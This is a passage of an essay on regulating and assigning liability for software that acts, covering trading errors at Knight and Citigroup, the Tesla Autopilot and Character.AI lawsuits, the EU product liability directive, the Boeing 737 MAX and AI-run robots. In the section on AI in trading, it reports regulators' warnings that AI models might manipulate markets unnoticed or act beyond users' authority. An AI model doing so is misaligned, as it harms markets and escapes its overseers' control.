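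Access to source code would probably have done little to prevent a failure like Knight's. An inspector could have read all the new code and found nothing wrong, because the problem was that one server didn't have it. The better argument for access is that it helps investigators. Aldrich and colleagues write that the cause of the May 2010 crash is so hard to establish partly because analysts can't see the algorithms that were active at the time. Requiring firms to preserve their code and provide it after a serious incident would have met much of that need, with less risk to their secrets.

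### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the dollar value into the box for the number of units, creating a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. Successive controls then reduced the size of the basket, according to the FCA.

| Stage | Stopped | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | None | $444 billion |
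| Blocks in the order system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the algorithmic trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions while the algorithm was selling | $163 billion | About $26 billion |

The algorithm was due to spread the sales over the rest of the day. It had sold only $1.4 billion by the time the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest at 9:10, 14 minutes after the first warning. Even so, a broad index of European shares outside the UK fell about 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

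The crucial limit was missing, although only about 0.3% of the mistaken basket reached buyers. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, points out that nothing blocked a basket because its total value was too high. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013. The same block in London would have stopped the whole sale before the algorithm received any of it.

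The London desk had a limit of $2 billion for each stock in a basket. The stocks in this basket averaged about $1.27 billion each, so a sale more than 7,000 times the intended size could mostly pass a check on each stock. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million.

The trader also received 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. Sixty-five of the warnings came from "hard" blocks that nobody at the desk could override. The rest came from "soft" blocks, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. A final window displayed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Hospitals have the same problem when nurses see too many pump alerts.

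Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally monitored such orders was away, and its replacement didn't act on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out nearly all the warnings about suspended orders, and that team emailed a colleague's desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticized Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them.

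An earlier error at Citigroup shows that a limit can contribute to a loss. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it into two orders small enough to pass the limit and sent the first, for 2 million shares with no maximum price, into the closing auction. Without the matching sale to offset it, the purchase drove up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

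The two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) notes that this was the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The Authority had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its controls since 2018. Most of the weaknesses Citigroup's own reviewers found had received attention by 2022, but there was still no limit on the total value of a basket in London.

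A person's mistake started the 2022 incident, but regulators treated it as a failure of algorithmic trading because the order system could pass the mistake straight to an algorithm. This classification is sensible because a human at the start provides little protection if software carries out the remaining steps faster than anyone can review them.

### AI in trading

Regulators have mostly applied these existing rules to AI. In September 2025 the FCA said it would rely on its current framework and didn't plan to add regulations for AI. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive software, including AI, to influence investors. This approach is reasonable for errors like Knight's and Citigroup's, because a pre-trade limit applies to an AI model's orders just as it does to any others.

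In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and then all sell at once under stress. It also suggested that a model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, or manipulate prices without its managers intending or knowing it. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. It suggested tracking the agents' actions and restricting what they can do.

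Pre-trade checks are much weaker against manipulation than against runaway software. A spoofer's orders can pass them by having ordinary sizes and plausible prices and staying within the firm's capital limits. The orders are illegal because the spoofer intends to cancel them. US prosecutors could show Sarao's intent partly from his messages to the people who built his trading software. If an AI model discovered spoofing by itself, there might be no such messages.

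## Whether liability can do the work of regulation

Pre-trade controls act before a bad order does damage, whereas liability deters carelessness only through the threat of having to pay afterwards. Tutt doubted that this deterrent could work for complex algorithms, while Herbosch is more hopeful. For decades there was little evidence either way, because people harmed by software rarely got as far as arguing in court about its faults.

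### Why software makers seldom paid

Many claims failed because the software licence typically limited the customer to a refund. If a $200 bookkeeping program lost a firm's invoices and cost it $50,000, the firm could expect to get $200 back. Berry (2000), a computer scientist, pointed out that makers of mass-market software therefore didn't have to be as careful as makers of household appliances.

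A customer who tried to avoid the licence by suing in tort then faced the economic loss doctrine, which generally bars tort claims for financial loss unless the defect also injured someone or damaged other property. One reason for the rule is that buyers and sellers can decide in a contract who bears such losses and set the price accordingly. Another is that financial losses spread. A failed payment system can delay thousands of businesses and then their suppliers, and courts have hesitated to make one company pay for all the losses.

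This rule makes liability a poor substitute for regulation in trading. If Knight Capital had bought its faulty router from another company, it could generally have claimed only what the contract allowed. Investors who sold at a bad price because of Citigroup's mistaken sale had no contract with Citigroup and had lost only money, so any negligence claim they brought would probably have failed.

Lawyers also disagreed about what software is. Under strict product liability, a maker pays for injuries caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care, but the doctrine covers only products, not services. *Software Product Liability* (1990) therefore treated whether software is a "good" or a "service" as a threshold issue. A boxed copy looks more like a good than a program written for one customer does. If the program mainly conveys information, its maker can also argue that it is speech protected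 by the First Amendment.

### A mushroom guide and a pilot's chart

In 1988 two people ate wild mushrooms they had identified with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it, and lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas, and held that publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of their books.

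The mushroom hunters' best argument was that several courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products. In one case, a company jet had crashed near Adirondack Airport, and the approach chart left out the highest hill nearby. A California court held that strict liability could apply even though a sheet of paper isn't dangerous in itself.

The Ninth Circuit accepted the chart rulings. It compared a chart to a compass, which can injure people by leading them over a cliff as well as by exploding, but thought the mushroom guide was more like a book on how to use one. It added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be like a compass.

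The distinction is narrow, since a person deciding whether a mushroom is deadly uses a guide much as a pilot uses a chart. Mintz, in *Strict Liability for Commercial Intellect*, criticized courts for artificially separating the intellectual part of a product, such as the recipe in a cookbook, from the physical part. But software that controls a machine falls fairly clearly on the same side as the chart, because a motor simply carries out the software's commands, while even a pilot has to read a chart and decide what to do.

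Bodily injury more fully removes the other two barriers, licence terms and the economic loss doctrine. A licence doesn't bind bystanders, and even for buyers, US commercial law presumes that a seller can't limit damages when consumer goods injure someone. The economic loss doctrine doesn't apply to bodily injury, so an injured person can recover lost wages and medical bills. But the mushroom hunters' case showed that information doesn't become a product just because someone is injured.

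### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. While he bent to look for the phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

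In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

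Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive award in particular, because the jury blamed the driver more than Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counted only the compensation Tesla owes.

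The verdict shows one advantage of liability over a human intervention test. Under such a test, a driver's presence is either enough or not, but the jury could decide that McGee was mostly to blame and still make Tesla pay for its part.

The case is weaker evidence that liability prevents harm. NHTSA's recall of Autosteer was not quick, but it still came 20 months before the verdict. More than seven years after the crash, the courts still hadn't finally decided whether Tesla must pay. The threat of lawsuits may have made Tesla more careful, but we can't tell from the case whether it did.

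### Whether an AI application is a product

A car is plainly a product, but an AI model that customers use over the internet is harder to classify. The main rulings so far concern chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its Character.AI chatbots for months, died by suicide. The company replied that its app was a service and that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

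In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from ideas the chatbots expressed. She drew partly on a 2022 ruling in a suit against the ride-hailing company Lyft. The plaintiff, who had been hit by a Lyft driver, alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver, and a Florida court accepted that the app was a product for the purposes of that claim.

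*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. Mondaq reports that the parties settled before the court reached the merits, and that courts had not adopted a general rule on when AI developers owe a duty or when their products are defective. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) sees a clearer trend, with courts extending to AI the approach they had used for social media, which looks at how software functions. Mondaq and Chambers can both be right, because a preliminary ruling can show how judges are thinking without settling the law.

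More rulings are likely. A California court combined a group of suits over ChatGPT in early 2026, according to National Law Review. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate strict liability case because of those suits, according to the Daily Journal (2026). In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

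Plaintiffs can also win without showing that software is a product, because they can sue a careless service provider for negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Whether software counts as a product matters most when a company was careful and its system failed anyway.

All these suits concern software that people read, watch or talk to, where the speech defence is strongest. A company whose model moves a robot arm would struggle to argue that a command to a motor expresses an idea, so courts should find the speech defence easier to resolve when a robot causes the injury than when a chatbot does.

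### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles by legislation much of what US courts are deciding case by case. It names software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the new directive's introductory recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers. The recitals also keep something like the distinction in *Winter* by excluding information such as the content of an e-book. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

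An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider whether the product keeps learning after sale and how it might be affected by other products that people can be expected to connect to it.

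Those things can be hard to prove against a company that holds all the technical records. If the claim is plausible, a court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

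If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. When a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

US law gives claimants some similar help. In 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that had exploded, and kept a presumption that the product was defective (Rabb, 2026, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*).

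The directive deals more directly than US law with parts and updates from other firms. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for a defective component that it installed or allowed someone else to install, and the component's maker is liable too. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Another firm's update counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorized it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer.

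No licence can exclude this liability. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover trading losses, so in Europe too a purely financial claim has to be brought under other law.

AI developers may also be able to defend themselves by arguing that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. Member states can remove this defence, but where it remains, it could be a strong one for the maker of a system that learns. The law firm CMS's *Physical AI* adds that it is hard to say what counts as a defect in such a system, or when it arises.

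In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault caused harm involving AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a careless operator, rather than a manufacturer, therefore still depend largely on national law.

### A robot arm with four companies behind it

Suppose a developer sells a model that turns camera images into movement commands. An integrator connects it to another company's robot arm and sells the system to a packaging firm. The developer later updates the model with the integrator's approval. After the update, the model misclassifies a worker's sleeve as a bag, and the arm follows its commands and crushes her hand. Her employer, the packaging firm, had removed a safety fence to speed up the work. Her losses come to 1 million dollars or euros.

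In the United States, workers' compensation would pay her medical bills and part of her wages without proof of fault. In return, she generally couldn't sue her employer. She could sue the other companies, and the integrator is the obvious target because it sold the finished system.

The rule for component makers, which the judge set out in *Garcia*, would probably protect the arm maker. A component maker is liable if its component was defective, or if it played a substantial role in integrating a sound component and the integration made the product defective. The arm was sound, and its maker had no role in connecting it to the model.

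If the court treats the model as a product, its developer is more exposed to liability, because the faulty update suggests that the component itself was defective. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed a similar claim against Google to proceed because the plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and helped integrate it. Making similar technology public would not have been enough alone.

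A jury might put 50% of the fault on the integrator, 30% on the developer and 20% on the employer. In a state such as Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share. The worker could therefore collect $800,000 through the lawsuit, and the insurer that paid her compensation benefits might reclaim some of it. If the integrator were bankrupt, she could lose its $500,000 share. Some other states would let her recover more from the developer.

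In the EU, the integrator would be liable for the full €1 million as manufacturer of the system, even though another company wrote the update. The developer would also be liable for the full amount, unless it could show that the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions. The worker could collect from either, so the integrator's bankruptcy would matter much less to her. The missing fence wouldn't reduce what they owed her, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when a third party is also at fault.

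| Company | Florida | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | $500,000 | Up to the full €1 million |
| Model developer | $300,000, if the model counts as a product | Up to the full €1 million |
| Arm maker | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Employer | Workers' compensation | Depends on national accident insurance and employment law |

The worker can't collect more than €1 million in total, and whichever company pays can then seek a contribution from the other. However, the integrator can't recover from a small software firm if it agreed in their contract not to. The result would also change if the employer had installed a different model without the integrator's approval, because a company that substantially modifies a product in this way can become its manufacturer in law.

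If the accident also stopped the packaging line for a week, in both the United States and Europe the employer would generally have to rely on its contract with the integrator to recover the lost income.

### Insolvency, missing proof and disasters

A right to compensation is worth little against a company with no money. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI's maker faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company has to compete with its other creditors.

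The possibility of bankruptcy also gives a company less reason to be careful. Suppose a firm with $20 million in assets sells a robot controller that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $1 million would be well worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than its $20 million. Its own expected loss is only $200,000, so it does better financially by leaving the safeguard out.

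Defenders of liability answer that the law can require such firms to carry insurance. An insurer that had to cover the whole billion would charge at least $10 million, but much less once the firm installed the safeguard. Injured people can also pursue a richer company further up the supply chain, as Garcia did with Google. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, although these schemes don't necessarily make companies safer.

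Insurance is probably the best of these answers, but insurers benefit when payouts are small as well as when customers are careful. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association joined the Chamber in asking the appeals court to reverse the verdict in *Benavides*.

Liability also requires proof of what caused the harm. The EU's presumptions help someone who knows which product hurt them, but not someone harmed by many programs acting on one another. Researchers had the full record of E-mini orders from the 2010 flash crash and still disagreed about its cause, so a court could hardly have divided the blame among the hundreds of firms trading that afternoon. When a single machine is involved, good records can show the cause. Insulin controllers keep such records because the FDA requires them, so liability in these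 cases depends on regulation for its evidence.

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Some defenders of liability therefore want courts to award heavy punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. A company would then pay for the danger it had created even if the disaster never happened. That would be a considerable change, because punitive damages traditionally require conduct that deserves punishment. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla's conduct did not deserve it.

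The nuclear industry has faced this problem for decades. The EU directive leaves out nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. Those conventions make the plant's operator liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance or other financial security, but the countries that joined them still license their reactors.

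## Does the pattern hold? Timing, exceptions and the choice of cases

Medicine, road transport, aviation and finance all now have binding rules for software that acts. The dates give limited support to the idea that software becomes regulated once it can act, and there are exceptions in both directions. If the idea were right, we would expect rules soon after such software comes into wide use, and few rules for software that only informs people.

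### Harm and rule in four industries

The dates below are for the United States. A rule counts if it has legal force and deals with the automated system itself, not only with the person using it.

| Case | First wide use | First notorious harm | First binding rule aimed at the software | Years from harm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | About 1980 | Therac-25 overdoses, from June 1985 | FDA design rules, October 1996 | 11 after |
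| Automated vehicles | About 2020 | Death in Tempe, March 2018 | Nevada law, June 2011 | 7 before |
| Drones | About 2013 | Pirker's flight, October 2011 | Remote ID, January 2021 | 9 after |
| Algorithmic trading | About 2005 | Flash crash, May 2010 | SEC market access rule, November 2010 | Half a year after |

The FDA's 1996 regulation made companies validate software as part of designing a medical device. Nevada's law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for self-driving cars, when hardly anyone had seen one.

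Several of these dates are matters of judgement. If only federal rules count, the first for automated vehicles is the crash-reporting order of June 2021, three years after the Tempe crash. Pirker's flight hurt nobody, so one could instead count from September 2017, when a drone hit an army helicopter near New York. That would cut the gap for drones to about three years. The SEC had proposed its market access rule before the flash crash, and Knight Capital's software failed only in 2012. For trading, one could also count from the 1987 crash, which many people blamed partly on computer-driven selling.

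### Three explanations

Trading software got its rule about five years after wide use began, compared with eight years for drones and about 16 for medical devices. If physical effects themselves brought regulation, the machines should have got rules sooner than the financial software. Physical danger may explain why people want rules, but it does not explain the timing.

These four cases are only weak evidence for another explanation, that public accidents force regulators to act. Three of the four rules followed the harm, but if a coin toss decided which came first, at least three would follow it 31% of the time. A gap of nine or eleven years also leaves room for many other causes. The flash crash may have sped up the SEC's work, but it can't have prompted a rule that the agency had already proposed.

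The dates best fit a third explanation, that rules come when a government body already has authority over the machine or the activity. The SEC could act quickly because it had long regulated brokers. The FAA lost years on drones because Congress had barred it from making rules for model aircraft. The FDA gained explicit power over how companies design devices only in 1990 and took six more years to use it. States already licensed drivers, so Nevada had an obvious reason to decide whether to allow cars to drive themselves.

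This is still weak evidence. A public body had authority in each of the four industries, so the table contains no case without one. It is also easy to decide afterwards that an agency's authority must have been clear because the agency acted quickly.

Google had lobbied for the Nevada law, which suggests a further cause. A company that wants to put a new machine on public roads may prefer a rule to uncertainty about whether the machine is legal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives an older example, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some aviation certification compulsory. Industry leaders championed that law because they thought aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential until the federal government made them safer.

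### Thermostats, garage doors, credit scores and encryption

A connected thermostat controls a home's heating in a closed loop, yet American companies can sell thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners and smart locks without any regulator approving the software. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, relies largely on voluntary standards and recalls. In January 2016 a faulty update drained the batteries of some Nest thermostats and left their owners without heating, but no approval rule followed. The UK has banned universal default passwords on connected consumer products since 2024, but the ban covers smart speakers as well as smart locks, so it doesn't depend on whether a product has an actuator.

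After automatic garage doors had crushed children, Congress passed a law in 1990 requiring new openers to reverse the door when it hits something. The severity of the harm apparently mattered more than the presence of a motor, since thermostats and vacuum cleaners also have motors or switches. Congress required only this interlock and did not regulate the rest of the opener.

Credit scoring is an equally clear exception on the other side, because it is regulated even though a score moves nothing physical and a loan officer can overrule it. Under rules that the Federal Reserve wrote in the 1970s, a scoring system may consider an applicant's age only if the system is statistically sound, and it may not count old age against anyone. A lender that refuses a loan must be ready to give specific reasons beyond a low score. The European Union's AI Act also treats software that assesses creditworthiness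 as high-risk. According to the amended timetable in Liu (2026), *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, the main duties apply to that group of systems from December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law from August 2028.

Encryption software only scrambles and unscrambles data, but until 1996 the US State Department required a licence to export strong encryption, under the same rules as weapons. The government feared that foreign adversaries would hide their messages, and arms-export law already gave it the power to act. It did so without an accident to prompt it. Encryption is therefore good evidence that existing authority matters. Credit scoring fits this explanation less well, because Congress had to pass new lending laws before regulators could deal with the scores.

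### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even strict approval before use can miss dangerous software. The FAA must approve an airliner's design before any airline can fly the plane, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS read only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the direction of the airflow (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). On the Ethiopian flight, that sensor indicated that the nose was pointing up roughly 75 degrees, while the other sensor's reading was consistent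 with a normal climb. If the pilots raised the nose, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the MCAS software passed certification. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. In 2013 its staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing function, partly to avoid extra certification requirements. Boeing relied on pilots to correct any malfunction, although most of them didn't know MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test and was not required to do so.

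The FAA had also handed much of the review to Boeing. Since the 1920s, US aviation agencies have let private experts, including manufacturers' employees, carry out some checks for them. The FAA's Seattle office, which mainly oversaw Boeing, had only about 40 staff. Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016. That September, according to Elias, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. In a survey that year, almost 40% of the Boeing employees who responded said they had encountered undue pressure while doing this work for the FAA.

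After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit. It expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was not fixed. It concluded that a revised pilot procedure would contain the risk until July 2019 while Boeing rewrote the software, but the second crash came that March.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But if the certification did comply, the committee's point is stronger, because following the rules did not make the plane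 safe.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a stronger argument against letting applicants control what examiners see than against requiring approval. Under self-certification, Boeing's engineers would have made the same decisions with even less scrutiny. A simple safeguard in the redesigned MCAS flight-control software would probably have prevented both crashes. The software now compares the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree.

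Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. A committee summary in AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* lists the main changes. The FAA must itself approve the company employees who act on its behalf and appoint safety advisers to work with them. The law forbids anyone to put undue pressure on these employees, and it requires manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety. But the FAA can still delegate work to company employees, as Flying (2021) noted.

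*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA said Boeing could again issue the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX and 787. These certificates cover individual finished planes and do not replace the FAA's approval of a design. Since the previous September, Boeing and government inspectors had alternated weeks doing the checks and reached similar findings. Comparing a company's results with an inspector's is a reasonable test of whether to trust the company, though Boeing knew the FAA was comparing them. *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* (airliners.de) reports that the US transport department's inspector general is examining how the FAA oversees Boeing and other manufacturers.

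### Cases that people remember

Medicine, cars, drones and trading are well-documented examples partly because they ended in regulation. Investigations, lawsuits and new rules leave records, while hardly anyone studies a machine that regulators ignored. In *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes shows that researchers can reach the wrong conclusion if they study only cases with the outcome they want to explain. When Geddes tested the arguments of three well-regarded political studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed each time.

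Suppose 100 kinds of machine gain software, and 80 of them have a widely reported accident. Regulators then pick 20 of the 100 at random and write rules for them. About 16 of those 20 will have had an accident. A researcher who looked only at the regulated kinds would find that most had accidents and might conclude that accidents cause regulation, although here they made no difference. To see the mistake, the researcher would have to look at the 80 unregulated kinds, of which about 64 had accidents too.

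Cases chosen in this way can still show that something isn't necessary for regulation. Nevada's law shows that regulation doesn't always need an accident, and credit scoring shows that it doesn't need an actuator. Showing that an actuator makes regulation more likely would take a sample with many more devices like thermostats.

Comparative studies of regulation have much the same weakness. In *New rules?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) compared British regulation of medicines, banks and climate change. They found that rules for medicines and banks grew unevenly after scandals, notably the thalidomide disaster and the financial crisis of 2007–8, whereas the Climate Change Act 2008 aimed to prevent future harm and drew on a rare political consensus. They conclude that waiting for evidence before regulating is a mistake, since regulation is often needed to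 gather it. The FDA's experience with the Therac-25 supports this, because hospitals had no duty to report the injuries. But all three cases are regulated sectors, so the study can't show how often a scandal leads to no regulation.

Research on disasters suggests that regulatory responses to them vary widely. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) cites an extensive literature on how crises stimulate regulation. A summary of *Policy Shock*, the book that contains this chapter, describes responses ranging from tighter standards to cosmetic changes that mask inaction. Wiener (2014), one of the book's contributors, wrote that crises "sometimes" change regulatory policy.

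The cases researchers choose can also shape their advice. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of writing that compares AI with nuclear technology, found that researchers writing about domestic safety rules tended to recommend adapting whichever oversight model they had studied. Someone who studies the FDA may propose approval before use, while someone who studies stock exchanges may prefer automatic limits.

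### Whether slow governance is the main risk

Liu, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, thinks the main danger from AI in robots is that governments will respond too slowly. He calls this "governance lag" and divides it into three kinds. Observational lag is the time it takes for the use of robots and its effects to become visible. Institutional lag is the time institutions then take to respond, and distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers and regions that lose out. Liu argues that delay makes other harms worse because they become entrenched before anybody deals with them, though he doesn't claim that delay always does more direct harm than, say, job losses.

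The long gaps for medical devices and drones fit this argument, but Nevada's early law does not. The length of a gap also depends on what counts as a response. Liu would count a formal regulatory review or any change to an enforceable duty, even without a general rule. By that standard, the FDA responded to the Therac-25 in 1986, when it declared the machine defective, rather than in 1996.

Liu also offers little evidence on physical safety, because he is mostly concerned with work and wages. He reports that factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but acknowledges that this figure mainly reflects conventional machines and that there is little data on robots run by general AI models. He says his historical examples, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, are only illustrations.

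Observational lag is the most useful of Liu's ideas for safety, because it can occur even where strict rules are in force. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 but didn't receive the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash. Liu proposes that companies using many robots report which model version each system runs, who supplied and integrated it, and where it operates. A regulator with those records could find every robot that shared a faulty model, even across manufacturers and industries.

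## AI agents that control robots

Companies are now building robots run by general-purpose AI models, which can take on a new job when given a new instruction, whereas an insulin controller only ever does one job. These robots provide the first evidence on whether rules written for single-purpose machines can also work for general-purpose agents. The best-documented ones at work in late 2026 each do one task in one controlled area, which makes them easier to regulate than might be expected of robots run by such models.

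### From a camera image to a motor command

A conventional factory arm repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. If a car door arrives ten centimetres out of place, a simple welding arm still goes to the programmed point. The integrator knows how far the arm can reach and so can fence off that area, with an interlock that stops the arm when someone opens the gate.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, by a US robot maker, describes how such a model runs a humanoid, a robot with a roughly human shape. If someone tells the robot to carry the bowls to the counter, three parts of the system work together:

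1. A slow part interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets a series of goals.
2. A faster part combines each goal with the camera images, the touch sensors in the fingertips and the position of every joint. It sets new targets for all the joints 200 times a second.
3. A third part keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second.

This is a closed loop because the sensors register the result and the cycle repeats. In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without human help, taking 61 actions in four minutes. A person could have stopped the robot but could not have reviewed its commands, because it received a thousand of them a second.

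Reading the code would not help much either. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code with the balance controller, a neural network that learned from more than 1,000 hours of human movement. The static analysis that the FDA offered to pump makers would reveal little about this network, because its behaviour depends mostly on millions of learned numbers. Figure also trained it entirely in simulation, and Perlo and colleagues warn that models trained this way can behave differently in the real world, which creates considerable scope for accidents.

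### What the robots do in late 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots companies shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. The research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 worldwide, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total at just over 22,000. But *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report of more than 40,000 from China alone. The disagreement supports Liu's case for making companies report which robots they use.

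IDC estimates that about 70% of these robots went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. By Counterpoint's figures, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or about 4,000 robots in total.

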